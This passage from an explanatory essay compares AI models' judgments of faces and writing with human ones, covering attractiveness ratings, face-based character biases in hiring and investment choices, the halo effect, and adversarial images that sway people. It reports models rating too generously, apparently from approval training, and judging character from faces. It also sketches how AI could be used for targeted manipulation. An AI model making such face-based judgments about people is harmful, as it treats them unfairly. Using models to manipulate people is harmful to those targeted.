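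The chatbots' scores agreed poorly with people's. People gave the faces an average of 3.02, while the chatbots' averages ranged from 4.41 for GPT-5.3 to 5.21 for Grok. A chatbot can rank faces in the same order as people and still give them different scores, for example by rating three faces 4, 4.5 and 5 when people rate them 2, 3 and 4. On a measure that requires the scores to match, where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between a chatbot and an individual person was 0.08 to 0.19, compared with 0.27 between two people.

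People rated the typical face in the set as less attractive than average and the chatbots rated it as more attractive, so they applied different standards to the same pictures. Neither average is objectively correct. Grandas and colleagues suggest that training on human approval makes chatbots less likely to give harsh answers. If so, better vision wouldn't close the gap. Subtracting about 1.5 points from every chatbot rating would remove most of it without changing the order of the faces.

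A uniform correction to the chatbots' ratings would not make their gaps between groups of faces match the human ones. After allowing for age and ethnicity, people rated men 0.65 points lower than women, while the chatbots rated them only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. Compared with people, all four chatbots also rated Black faces more favourably relative to White ones. To match human ratings fully, a chatbot would have to reproduce the human gaps. The researchers warn, however, that the ethnic differences may be specific to this set of faces.

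Chatbots may rank faces in much the same order as people do without perceiving them similarly. They learn from pictures paired with text, and Grandas and colleagues think they may have absorbed the way people describe attractive faces. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training*, reports on networks that developed a preference for attractive faces on their own, which suggests that some of human taste may come from the basic ways brains process images. The two explanations are compatible, since visual processing could influence which faces seem more attractive without determining how generous the scores are.

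Judgments of written work also show that an AI can read something correctly without valuing it as people do. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* compared chatbots with human reviewers of the same abstracts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, ChatGPT's agreement with the reviewers was 0.62 on the quality of the results section but 0.27 on impact and 0.23 on applicability. Gemini's scores were 0.57, 0.04 and 0.06. The human reviewers may have agreed less with each other about impact, which would limit how high a chatbot could score.

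### Whether a model should share people's mistakes

A model that shares human tastes and errors is useful for predicting people. Psychologists who study creativity, for example, ask participants for unusual uses of everyday objects and need raters to score thousands of answers. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* found that GPT-4 distinguished more creative answers from less creative ones about as well as human raters did in 80% of cases. GPT-4's scores left a substantial part of the variation in human ratings unexplained, so the model could replace some raters but could not reliably predict how people would rate a particular answer.

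Predicting people's impressions is riskier when those impressions are false. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, reports that ChatGPT's ratings of how trustworthy and dominant faces look generally follow average human ratings. People make such judgments quickly and confidently, but research has found that these judgments have little or no basis in reality.

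Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, examined how far models share this error. They showed GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces that differed in features known to make people look more competent or trustworthy, and asked it to choose one. It reliably chose the face that people would choose. It did the same with photographs of macaques that people had rated as mean or nice, though it is very unlikely to have seen these photographs with such labels in training.

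GPT-4o also used the faces to decide who was more likely to be a serial killer, whom to hire as a university president and whose startup deserved investment. The more capable models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same bias, usually more strongly, in judging competence and in the hiring and investment decisions. Lehr and colleagues contrast this with the models' tendency not to endorse stereotypes about race and gender, and conclude that developers have trained away particular biases without training models to judge fairly in general.

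A related human error is the halo effect, crediting attractive people with unrelated virtues. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues tested seven open models for it, using 924 face images and 91 situations. Grandas and colleagues cite the results as evidence that models show the effect too. A model with either bias would score higher on a test of behavioural alignment than a model without it.

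A model can predict a human error without making it. A human-like answer is useful when an employer asks which of two candidates the interviewers will find more competent, but harmful when the employer asks whom to hire. A model could answer both questions from the same representation of the candidates' faces, using different readouts, so human-like perception doesn't force it to adopt human prejudice. But someone has to decide which human judgments the model should act on. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that in fields such as protein folding and drug design, where people's intuitions are poor, a model should match the laws of nature instead.

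Manipulators can also exploit the weaknesses that people and models share. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk on the experiments with barely visible perturbations, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) warned that AI could make highly targeted manipulation possible. An attacker could use a model to try millions of variations on an image and show people only the most effective. Sohl-Dickstein worries more about video, sound and text generated for one person from their online history, which might be far more addictive or persuasive than anything a social media feed can now assemble from existing posts.

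The experiments support this only in part. A two-point shift in which picture people say looks more like a cat is a much weaker effect than a change in what they buy or believe. But perturbations from robust models had a much stronger effect, which suggests that a model that responds to images more as people do can be a better tool for finding out what sways them, whether it is used to exploit that influence or to guard against it.
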